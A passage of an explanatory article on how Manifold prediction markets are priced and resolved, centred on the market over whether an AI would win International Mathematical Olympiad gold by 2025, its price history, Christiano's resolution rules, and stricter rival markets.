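# How Manifold's best-known markets on AI milestones were priced and resolved

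## How a Manifold market is priced and resolved

In a prediction market, people trade shares on whether an event will happen. A share pays a fixed sum if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so its price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold, a website for such markets, in December 2021. Its users trade with play money and write the questions themselves, which makes it easy to open a market on almost anything. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) counted well over 2,000 markets on Manifold in August 2024, compared with 504 on the real-money exchange Polymarket.

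Many of Manifold's questions are about AI, such as whether a system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, pass a Turing test, or make a watchable film by some date. The price of such a market estimates the chance that a particular judge, usually the person who wrote the question, will rule YES under that question's wording, rather than the probability of the milestone itself.

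Manifold's play money is called mana (Ṁ). According to Manifold's FAQ, new users start with Ṁ1,000 and can buy more, but cannot turn mana into cash. In their launch post, Manifold's founders argued that real money puts newcomers off, and that prices would still be accurate as long as some players traded to win. The evidence mostly supports them. Rasooly and Rozzi report that, as of November 2023, markets priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. Mana had some monetary value then, because users could donate it to charity at Ṁ100 to the dollar. In April 2024, Manifold announced a tenfold cut in that rate, and the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in the following week, so at least some traders cared what their mana could buy.

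### From trades to a probability

A yes-or-no market has two kinds of share. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it resolves NO, so one of each is always worth Ṁ1. An automated market maker, a formula attached to a pool of both kinds of share, is always available to trade, so traders do not have to wait for someone to take the other side. It moves the price after each purchase.

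Take a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares. Write $y$ for the number of YES shares in the pool and $n$ for the number of NO shares. The price of YES is

$$\frac{n}{n+y}$$

which here is 50%. A trader now spends Ṁ100 on YES. The market maker converts the Ṁ100 into 100 new YES shares and 100 new NO shares and adds them to the pool, which then holds 1,100 of each. It pays the trader just enough YES shares to bring the product of the two holdings back to its old value, 1,000 × 1,000. This is the constant-product rule. If $q$ is the number of shares paid out, then

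$$(1{,}100-q)\times 1{,}100 = 1{,}000{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad q\approx 190.9$$

The pool now holds 909.1 YES shares and 1,100 NO shares, so the new price is 1,100 / 2,009.1, or about 54.8%. In any pool, a trader who spends $x$ on YES receives $x(n+x+y)/(n+x)$ shares, where $y$ and $n$ are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool before the trade.

Leaving fees aside, the trader has paid about Ṁ0.52 a share, which is between the old price and the new one. The trader will make Ṁ90.9 if the market resolves YES and lose Ṁ100 if it resolves NO, whatever anyone else does afterwards. If a second trader thinks 50% was right and spends Ṁ90.9 on NO, they get 190.9 NO shares and the price returns to exactly 50%. The two traders have now paid in a total of Ṁ190.9, which is the amount that whichever of them is right will receive.

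Traders move a market's probability by buying YES when their own estimate is above the price and NO when it is below, because they expect to gain from the difference. Rasooly and Rozzi prove that this holds for risk-averse traders too, although they stop buying before the price reaches their estimate. The resulting price is an average of traders' estimates weighted by mana spent, so a confident trader with a large balance counts for more than a dozen doubtful traders with small balances.

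A trade moves the price less in a deeper pool. With 10,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ100 would raise the price only to 50.5%. The starting price also matters. In the original pool, going from 50% to 55% takes about Ṁ106, but going from 90% to 95% takes about Ṁ1,360, and no finite sum reaches 100%. Popular markets also tend to have deeper pools, because Manifold adds Ṁ20 to the pool for each of the first 50 traders and Ṁ5 for each one after that, according to its undated page *Guidance for running a market*.

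Manifold's own formula is a generalisation of the constant-product rule. It holds $y^{p}\,n^{1-p}$ constant, where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed when the market opens, and the price becomes

$$\frac{pn}{pn+(1-p)y}$$

When $p$ is one half, this is the same as the rule above. Changing $p$ lets a market open at prices other than 50% without leaving shares out of the pool. Under the rule above, a creator who had 1,000 shares of each kind and wanted to start at 10% could put only 111 of the NO shares into the pool with the 1,000 YES shares. With $p$ set to 0.1, the creator can put in all 1,000 of each.

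The idea for this pricing rule comes from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) cites Manifold among the projects that applied Uniswap's rule to predictions without arguing that it would work there, then provides such an argument. It proves that every market maker in a broad family, including this one, implicitly defines a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A trader who cares only about average profit should therefore keep buying until the price equals their own estimate.

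Markets created before 15 March 2022 used a dynamic parimutuel system. Stephen Grugett's *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets' Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system* gives the price as $y^2/(y^2+n^2)$, where $y$ and $n$ here are the shares that traders held. Later bets could reduce an earlier trader's winnings. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, from 2022, gives the new system's fixed payout as the reason for the change.

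### Limit orders and large traders

A limit order is a standing offer to buy YES or NO at a stated price. Manifold fills each trade from limit orders first and uses the market maker only when no limit order matches. If someone has offered to buy NO at 30%, a YES buyer who would otherwise push the price above 30% trades with that person instead, and the price stays at 30% until the order is filled.

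Large orders can hold a price for a long time. Comments on the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* record one order for Ṁ10,000 of NO at 72% and another for Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%. A NO share at 72% costs Ṁ0.28, so the first order covers about 35,700 shares, and YES buyers would have had to spend about Ṁ25,700 to fill it. In the worked pool, which has no such orders, roughly Ṁ600 moves the price from 50% to 72%. The YES order at 70% would have taken much less to fill, about Ṁ4,300 spent on NO.

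A price that stays the same for months may therefore reflect the balance of one or two accounts more than agreement among traders. People who disagree can trade against the limit order, but they must tie up mana until the market resolves, which may take years. Manifold does lend users part of the value of their positions.

Even a small push to a Manifold market's price can last for weeks. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi took 817 markets and randomly chose whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the two groups they had pushed. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days, which suggests that other traders either didn't know the right price or didn't care enough to restore it. The push faded by 33% in the first week in markets with more traders, and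 by 17% in those with fewer. The average market in the sample had only 27 traders, and the experimenters left out any that would have cost more than Ṁ200 to move, so the finding applies less strongly to the best-known AI markets.

### Who decides the outcome

By default, the creator of a Manifold market resolves it. Under Manifold's FAQ, creators should set clear criteria in advance but can use their own judgement, and questions can be openly subjective. Trading stops on the closing date, which the creator can extend. The market pays out only when someone resolves it, in one of four ways.

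| Resolution | 100 YES shares pay | 100 NO shares pay |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Ṁ100 | Ṁ0 |
| NO | Ṁ0 | Ṁ100 |
| A percentage, say 30% | Ṁ30 | Ṁ70 |
| N/A | what the trader spent | what the trader spent |

Manifold advises creators to resolve a market to a percentage only when they have a good justification. Resolving a market N/A cancels it and takes back profits from shares that traders had already sold, which can leave an account with a negative balance. In 2022 creators could choose N/A themselves. Under the current FAQ only moderators and staff can, and Manifold warns creators there not to open a market expecting it to be resolved N/A.

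Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are vague or that events have made unworkable, and tells them not to exploit loopholes in their own markets. Clarifications usually appear as dated updates at the foot of the description. The Olympiad market has one from 25 July 2024 that changes "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025", a difference of up to a year for anyone who had taken the title to mean the start of 2025. By February 2025 Manifold also had an AI tool that turned creators' comments into updates, so a passing remark could end up in the criteria. The description of Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* includes one such update, labelled as an AI summary of a creator comment.

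Creators may trade in their own markets. The FAQ suggests doing so for personal goals, with the creator betting YES and others betting NO. James Grugett has recalled that almost everyone the founders told about this, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it was crazy. The exception was the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave them a grant. The obvious concern is that creators who bet have a stake in the outcome they decide, so some promise in the market description not to bet. Manifold's guidance discourages creator trading only in limited cases. A market whose answer only the creator or close friends can know does not count towards the site's rankings unless the creator stays out of the trading, gives friends no inside advantage and says at the start what evidence will settle it.

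Critics have objected to the looseness of this system. In a reply to *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Manifold's team defended letting creators resolve markets but conceded that ambiguity was driving some users away.

### When moderators or the company step in

In an early FAQ, Manifold wrote that "Nothing" happens when a creator resolves a market wrongly, and advised people to avoid judges they did not trust. Moderators can now overturn a resolution in what the current FAQ calls exceptional circumstances.

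Manifold's undated written rules for moderators are more specific. If the answer is obvious and the creator has been inactive for two weeks, a moderator may resolve the market at once. If the creator is active, the moderator messages them and gives them a day to respond. If the criteria are hard to interpret, the moderators first try to get a ruling from the creator, and may wait a couple of months for it. If that fails, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree that the evidence leans far enough one way. Otherwise the market resolves to N/A.

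Moderators need stronger grounds to reverse a creator's decision. They correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong under the market's criteria. If someone could defend the ruling, "even if poorly", they leave it in place and only comment. The first time a creator profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling, moderators give them the benefit of the doubt and a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious. The creator's reading of a badly worded question therefore usually stands, so traders are betting on how the creator will interpret the question as much as on AI.

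Manifold itself is responsible for resolving some markets from the start. One example is *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, live in November 2026, which Manifold manages and resolves, according to the market's description. It uses play money, like other Manifold markets, and links to a real-money version on MNX.

### Cash-prize markets

For about five months, Manifold also ran markets that paid out in dollars. It announced them on 18 September 2024 and announced their end on 13 February 2025. Manifold told users in *Why pivot* that it was making the change because the site was not working as a business. To offer these markets legally, it used a sweepstakes model. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explained, a customer buys points, receives sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, gambles the tokens and redeems the winnings for money. Manifold's token, Sweepcash, was worth about a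 dollar.

A cash-prize market shared its page, question, description and comments with an ordinary mana market, but its trades were separate, so it had its own price. Under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, only adults in 46 US states could take part, and only Manifold's staff could resolve the cash version, while the creator still resolved the mana version. The two could end differently, as when staff cancelled the cash version of the Olympiad market while the mana version carried on. The cash version of Manifold's *Will Manchester City win the 2024/25 Premier League?* resolved at 1.0% on 12 February 2025, months before the season ended.

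### Dating an old price

The chart on a market's live page shows its full price history, so it is the definitive source for past prices. Many pages survive only as stored text without the chart, and for those the next best evidence is a dated article that quotes the price. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reports that a market on AI-made films jumped from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI released its video generator Sora.

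Comments help too, because Manifold attaches a note of the commenter's trade to some of them. A note that someone bought Ṁ1,000 of YES shows the direction of the trade but not the price. If the note shows a newly opened limit order to buy NO at 72%, still unfilled, the price was no higher than 72% at the time.

The date a page was stored is only the latest possible date for what it shows. The stored copy of the Olympiad page is from May 2025, but it gives the resolution date of the market's cash version as "Dec 9", with no year. Cash-prize markets existed only from September 2024 to February 2025, so the year must be 2024. Further down, a trader asks why the price is only 70%, in reply to a comment linking to OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model. The trader therefore saw that price between September 2024 and May 2025, and the text of the page alone does not narrow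 the date much further.

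## The market on an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025

In February 2022 Austin Chen opened a market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. By July 2025 about 2,900 people had traded in it, according to Manifold, and trading volume was about Ṁ5 million. The price was 45% a few days before the 2025 contest, at which models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. The market resolved YES later that year.

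The IMO is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and must write full proofs, which human experts mark, each out of 7. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that measures AI progress, pointed out that a gold medal is an awkward measure of AI ability. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the cut-off depends on what the students found hard, which may differ from what an AI finds hard. Gold took four complete solutions in three of the previous ten years and five in the other seven.

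### The bet behind the market

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI, and they disagree about how abruptly it will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a concrete prediction they disagreed on, and the best they could find was about the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve a contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky had given gold at least a 16% chance.

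Both men thought gold unlikely, so the outcome could shift their relative standing only a little. Christiano measured the shift in bits, by comparing the probabilities that the two had given to whatever happened:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would earn one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none did. Taken literally, one bit means someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this was far too strong for a question neither man had spent much time on. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

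He also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze, which he put at perhaps 20%, would not change his views.

The question's main weakness had already come up in the comments under Christiano's post. He accepted that gold was a noisy target, because AI would get four tries and one of the four papers would probably suit it. For example, a former IMO silver medallist argued that a program with specialised solvers might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve Problem 6, which was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In 2025, two AI systems scored 35 points and failed to solve Problem 6, which was also in combinatorics.

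### From 58% to 85%

Chen announced his market in the same comments. It would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The prices that can be dated, at least roughly, are these:

| When | Price of YES | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet on NO |
| 25 July 2024 | 69% | DeepMind announced a silver-medal score |
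| Autumn 2024 | about 70% | OpenAI announced o1 |
| January 2025 | 81% to 85% | OpenAI had announced o3 |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | Language models did badly on the US olympiad |
| By 12 July 2025 | 45% | The contest was days away |
| On or soon after 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-medal score |

The first two prices deserve little weight. They were several times higher than the estimates of the two people whose disagreement the market was about, and a single trader caused the entire 18-point drop. That trader called the bet a steal on the merits but complained that it would lock up the money for years. A member of Manifold's team replied with ideas for reducing lock-up, such as small interest-free loans. Another commenter later recalled that the market had behaved oddly at first. The market also opened under Manifold's older parimutuel payout system.

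The price rose sharply in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language called Lean so that a computer can check every step, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, which specialises in geometry, solved Problem 4. Before the announcement, someone posted on Manifold about a retracted article that reported the silver and may have broken an embargo. Manifold marks some comments with the price change around them, and that one is marked +20%. A later comment, which begins "It's over" and links to DeepMind's announcement, is marked +30%. If the two marks record separate moves, the price was near 20% before the rumour and rose to about 69% within days.

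The price stopped there because the bet required the AI to work within the contest's time limits, and DeepMind's systems had taken up to three days on some problems. People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand. Traders on Manifold pointed out that the 2025 problems might not suit the AI, or that DeepMind might decide another attempt was not worth the expense.

After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the price was about 70%, almost exactly where it had been in July. The announcement gave traders a reason to buy, since o1 could spend longer on harder problems and did well at competition mathematics without a special system for it, and it prompted at least one purchase of Ṁ1,000 of YES. The large limit order to sell at 72%, described in the previous section, may have helped keep the price from rising. The price could also have fallen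 and recovered between the two observations, and one trader that autumn was asking whether this was the "valley of disillusionment".

The later jump to 85% followed OpenAI's announcement of its next model, o3, in December 2024. In January 2025 one trader complained that the price had risen too much because of o3, since the original reason for optimism had been AlphaProof, and there had been no recent news of it. Another replied that o3 offered a second route to gold, so YES no longer depended on DeepMind alone. Sceptics pointed out that o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous proofs, which are all that IMO contestants are graded on.

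By then the market was so liquid that one trader's Ṁ5,000 purchase of YES that month moved the price only from 81% to 82%. In the previous section's pool of 1,000 shares of each kind, the same purchase would have moved it from 81% to 98%.

### "Built before the IMO" or "by the end of 2025"

The market's description quoted both men, whose predictions differed slightly. Christiano's prediction concerned an AI "built before the IMO" that could win gold at it. He had borrowed this from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for AI systems. Yudkowsky started from the same challenge, then noticed that it required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. He thought this was a foolish obstacle and said he would stand by his 16% probability of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

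The difference matters because solutions to IMO problems appear online almost at once. A model trained in October 2025 may have had the answers to the July problems in its training data, and a high score would then reflect memory more than mathematical ability. A trader on Manifold therefore called the year-end deadline "nuts". He expected some company to announce in December that it had filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data, which he did not believe anyone could do reliably. The resolution would then depend on whether two people he knew little about found the claim fair, and YES would be more likely because only one of them had to accept it.

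Chen changed the title to "by the end of 2025" on the day of DeepMind's announcement. When traders pressed him that autumn, he ruled on Manifold that the later deadline stood unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. If the two men disagreed, he would give them time to confer, but he would still resolve the market YES on a single confirmation.

His ruling left open which year's problems counted. In January 2025 a trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's new models on the 2024 paper. He argued that a model that had never seen those problems and solved enough of them in time would have shown the capability, so the two men need not wait another five months. Eric Neyman, whose Manifold comment is marked with a Ṁ10,000 purchase of NO, disagreed. Neyman said that if o3 scored gold on the 2024 paper, but no model built before the 2025 contest scored gold on the 2025 paper, the market would have to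 resolve NO, because o3 did not exist before the 2024 contest.

Neyman's argument fit the text better. AdamK's strongest point was that the market depended on what Christiano and Yudkowsky acknowledged, and they could be as generous as they liked. The trader who spent Ṁ5,000 on YES worried that one of them might announce that the prediction had come true in spirit but not to the letter.

Christiano then wrote in the Manifold thread that he would judge only by the 2025 contest and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. That ended the argument about old papers, although Yudkowsky had not commented.

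Manifold's staff had already cancelled the cash-prize version of the market in December 2024 because of its loose criteria. When a trader asked why it had closed, the reply on Manifold was that the criteria were not good enough for a cash market and that the conversion had been done "in haste".

### Christiano's long clarification

Traders kept asking for more detail in the spring of 2025. Yudkowsky replied on Manifold, saying only that the debate had been noticeable and that he expected he and Christiano would work out how it had settled. Christiano answered there at length by June, when *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to his comment. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems to win gold. Most of what he added was about ways a company might make its own system look better than it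 was.

The system had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours. Companies might report only the time spent on the problems their systems solved, so Christiano needed a rule for estimating the time spent on the others. Say a system solves Problem 4 almost instantly and Problem 5 in two hours, but fails at Problem 6, and its makers don't report how long it spent on that one. Christiano would assume it spent as long on Problem 6 as on Problem 5, for a total of four hours, and would count Problem 5. If Problem 5 had taken three hours, the total would be six and he would not count it. If a company gave no times at all, even when he asked, and its system looked like one that benefits from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume it had run over. He thought this was the only one of his timing worries that might really come up.

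The AI could not earn partial credit, so it needed enough complete solutions to reach the gold cut-off. A human contestant can also count a few points from unfinished proofs toward it.

Under the market's rules, a company could not make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report only the one that won gold, or define a hundred systems and report only the best. It could divide the computing power of a single attempt among a hundred approaches, as long as an automated rule picked the answer. The system could draft many proofs of a problem but had to submit only one. If a hundred companies each made their own attempt, any one success would count.

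A company could grade its own AI's proofs, and Christiano would accept the grades if they looked defensible. He did not want to quibble over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle the market using his own estimate of the probability that a contest jury would have given full credit on enough problems. He would assume that the AI had a capable human team leader to argue its case, as students do. He would lean towards pessimism about proofs that no human could have written, for example because of their length.

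**Formal problems.** People could translate the problems into a formal language, as long as the translation would not help a human contestant. If a problem required a number and then a proof, the AI had to find the number itself.

"Built before" meant that by the start of the contest, the software and computers had to exist and someone had to have chosen the system and settings. Christiano would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the contest, unless there were clear signs that it had adjusted the system after failing. After a week he would grow suspicious, since a company making an honest attempt had no reason to wait.

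This bound Christiano but not Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote that he would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt late in 2025, but that it would not be crazy, and the market would probably resolve YES. Traders had argued over the question's wording for months, but Christiano thought he would have given 10% instead of 8% to a version that allowed such attempts.

### Why the price fell to 45%

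The price was still about 82% in the spring and had dropped to 45% by 12 July. No single announcement accounts for that.

In the spring, commenters gave several reasons for buying NO. In March, leading language models had scored below 5% on the US olympiad, the contest that helps select the American IMO team. One trader noted that the market was not limited to language models, but much of its rise over the winter had been based on them. People asked to make the case for NO cited AlphaProof's failure at combinatorics and the time limit. Epoch AI was surprised that Google had not entered AlphaProof for the US olympiad or the Putnam, the leading American contest for undergraduates, and thought that Google might have stopped investing in it or found further progress too expensive.

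The tighter rules may also have lowered the price of Chen's market. Once Christiano had ruled out late attempts, timeouts and partial credit, there were fewer ways for it to resolve YES. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, covered only the 2025 contest and had stricter rules from the start. Its price fell from 69% in the spring to 51% by 24 May and 38% by 9 July. Christiano's clarification could not have changed what that question meant, yet its price fell by 31 points, against 37 for Chen's. The dates do not match exactly, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the fall in Chen's market came from lower expectations of what AI would do in July, and only a little from the wording.

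Those lower expectations are harder to justify than commenters made them sound. Language models were improving quickly while the price fell. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that reasons for longer, had solved one of the harder problems from the same US olympiad. Just before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. If traders agreed with that figure and were counting on AlphaProof alone, a price of 45% would mean that they saw about a one-in-three chance that Google would release no result or that its gold would not meet the market's rules.

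Epoch AI was much less hopeful about language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or a silver. Not everyone building the models had been confident either. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei recalled that a colleague asked him during his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold. He had thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

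### Two scores of 35, and the resolution

On Saturday 19 July 2025, Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025) reported the same day, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, that the model had worked under the students' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. It solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 of 42 points, the cut-off for gold. OpenAI arranged the marking itself, with three former IMO medallists who had to agree on every score.

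Google announced its result on the Monday. An advanced version of Deep Think had solved the same five problems for the same 35 points, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The IMO's own coordinators had marked the proofs. Google won gold with a language model that wrote in English, not with AlphaProof, the system many traders had been waiting for.

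After OpenAI's announcement, the price of YES jumped to 93%. The commenter who reported this under Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. Another commenter thought it plainly met Yudkowsky's own wording, which required the technical capability to exist by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's result also fits Christiano's stricter rules well. The model kept to the time limit and solved five problems completely, so its score did not depend on partial credit. Christiano had said he would accept a company's own marking, and the announcement came three days after the second day of the contest, well within the week in which he would trust such a claim. It was still unclear whether OpenAI had finalized its system in advance and made only one attempt, but Google's result two days later made a YES resolution depend less on the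 answer.

Christiano settled it. A later comment under his post reports that the market had resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". The comment does not quote him and is undated, so the resolution can be dated only to between 19 July and 14 November 2025. It may have come early in that period, though the evidence is weak. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was meant to defer to Chen's market where possible, and it resolved on 29 July.

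The result counted against the forecaster who had written the tighter rules, and that forecaster acknowledged it. Nobody had to decide what "by the end of 2025" meant.

### An easy paper with one brutal problem

The market resolved YES partly because of which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that, by bad luck, the exam's problems revealed little about what AI could do. The article relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team (not the Chen who created the market). On his scale, 5 is easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal".

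| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | OpenAI and Google models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 paper had only one hard problem, and its other five were rated 25 or below, as in only one other paper since 2000. On this argument, the result showed only that the limit of the models' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50. Models had already solved problems rated above 25. The US olympiad problem that Deep Think solved in May was rated 30, and AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof missed gold that year even though it solved a hard problem, while the 2025 models won gold without solving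 any problem rated above 25.

Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little new in them. The models solved Problem 3 by persisting with the obvious approach, which is enough to solve it. A person can solve Problem 1 with a one-sentence observation about a triangle, but the models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same result, apparently because they could not reason visually about the triangle.

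The argument is convincing about the exam's difficulty, but less convincing in its claim that little had changed. MathArena, a project that evaluates AI on recent contests, gave the same problems to models already on sale. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3 when given four tries and earned partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. None of them solved Problem 1, the easiest on the exam. The experimental models produced five complete proofs with one submission each. Epoch AI accepts that this was a real gain in reliability, and finds it interesting because no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. A trader who bought NO at 45% because they didn't trust language models to write a watertight proof was wrong on an important point, even if the exam was on the easy side.

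### Christiano on his own estimate

Before the contest, Christiano explained his 8% estimate in the same long comment on Manifold. His first guess, in 2021, had been even lower, as he thought gold was much more than five years away. He raised it within the week after looking at actual problems and medal cut-offs. There had been no new progress in AI, so he did not think his early error was about AI. He called it a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Yudkowsky had also picked out the claim he most disagreed with, which introduced a selection effect. Christiano thought that this bias, and a wish to stay consistent with what he had first said, had also lowered his final estimate.

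But he thought the main explanation was that public progress in AI mathematics over those years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected, about a one-in-ten surprise. That is a fair defence of an 8% forecast, although anyone whose low forecast failed could say the same, and a single event is not enough to test it.

He had also written that the main danger to his forecast was a traditional automated theorem prover that could solve the easy problems, the geometry and some standard kinds of algebra. He thought that would be enough for gold in perhaps 10% to 20% of years, probably ones in which four solutions sufficed. That description fits DeepMind's 2024 systems rather well, but the systems that reached gold in 2025 were general language models, and gold that year took five solutions.

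Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard, unfamiliar combinatorics problems, and in 2025 none did. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and this did not happen. It nearly happened in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which almost no student managed. His 2022 definition normally counted Problem 6 as the hardest, but used Problem 3 instead if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3.

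## Olympiad markets with stricter rules, and why some resolved NO

Chen's market was one of several on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad in 2025. Some of the others had rules that excluded the systems that earned the two scores of 35, so someone who correctly predicted both scores could still have lost money by buying YES.

Four questions show how much the rules varied. The Manifold users jack, Lovre and RichBran created three of them, and the fourth was on the real-money exchange Polymarket.

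| | jack | Lovre | RichBran | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI counts | Any, including a private one | One that some outsiders could use before the contest | One released, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest | One that wins either of two named AI challenges |
| Time limit | The students' | None stated | The students', or "equivalent performance" later | None stated |
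| Deadline | Reported by 20 August 2025 | None stated | Claimed by 1 September 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Evidence | Reliable publications | Proof that outsiders had run the AI and got the solutions | Developers, reputable sources or papers | The two challenges themselves |
| Outcome | OpenAI's score fits the rules | NO on 29 July 2025 | Last known price 5% | Last known price 0.1% |

### A time limit and a one-month deadline

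jack's market is the one whose price the previous section compared with Chen's. Under its rules on Manifold, the AI had four and a half hours for each set of three problems but could use any amount of computing power in that time. It could work in formal or ordinary language. It could not search the internet or have the problems in its training data. jack allowed a month for reporting the result so that companies could check and publish their scores, but the published solutions would have little time to leak into a model's training.

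A trader pointed out that these rules did not require developers to finish their system before the contest, so they could read the problems, adjust the system to suit them and try again. jack replied that most systems were private, so outsiders could not check when one had been finished. jack also wanted rules that would have counted DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal score if its systems had kept to the time limit, and knew of no check that would prevent the cheating without excluding such a result.

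Traders also disagreed about repeated attempts, which the written rules did not cover. One hoped that the AI would get a single submission per problem, as students do. Another answered that a system writing formal proofs could make a billion attempts, since all that mattered was solving the problem.

After OpenAI's result, these arguments mostly stopped mattering. Willison reported that its model had worked under the students' rules, and the company announced the score a month before jack's deadline. jack did not require anyone to release the model, so the result satisfied every rule that outsiders could check. The market had been at 77% when it had 52 traders, and at 38% just before the contest.

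### Lovre's NO and the scaffolding paper

Lovre asked whether members of the public could get a gold-medal score from an AI that was already accessible before the contest. An AI counted as "publicly accessible" if even a few people outside the company could use it, provided there was credible evidence that they had run it and produced the solutions. In February 2025, Lovre clarified on Manifold that a model in outside safety testing, as OpenAI's o3-mini had been in January, would count, but a tool that only Google's staff could use, such as AlphaProof, would not. The aim was to limit how much information about the problems could reach the AI. Lovre wondered whether it would have been better to ask if an AI would write its solutions on the days of the contest, a question that might well have resolved YES.

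One trader who sold YES shares had anticipated that a lab might build a model capable of gold but need months to prepare it for release. This is roughly what happened. OpenAI's model was experimental, and Google planned to give its own to trusted testers before subscribers, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. A YES resolution therefore depended on someone getting a gold-medal score from a model that outsiders could already use.

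On 29 July 2025 Lovre resolved the market, citing MathArena's evaluation and calling the answer "a clear NO". MathArena had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and none scored well enough even for bronze, as Marcus noted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 31.6% of the marks, or about 13 points out of 42, while gold required 35. *MathArena* (2025), the project's own paper, reports that the top models scored slightly under 40%.

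A user called placebo_username objected and linked to a new paper, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. Huang and Yang (2025) had used that model to solve Problems 1 to 5, the same five that OpenAI and Google had solved. The user also asked why Lovre had not given people time to try clever prompting on older models.

Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one solution 20 times. Because the answers were now public, people writing prompts could steer a model towards them, perhaps without meaning to. Lovre added, half joking, that someone could even paste the solutions into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them.

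What Huang and Yang had built was scaffolding, a program that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) to think before each reply, which they found was too few for a typical Olympiad problem. They split the work into steps:

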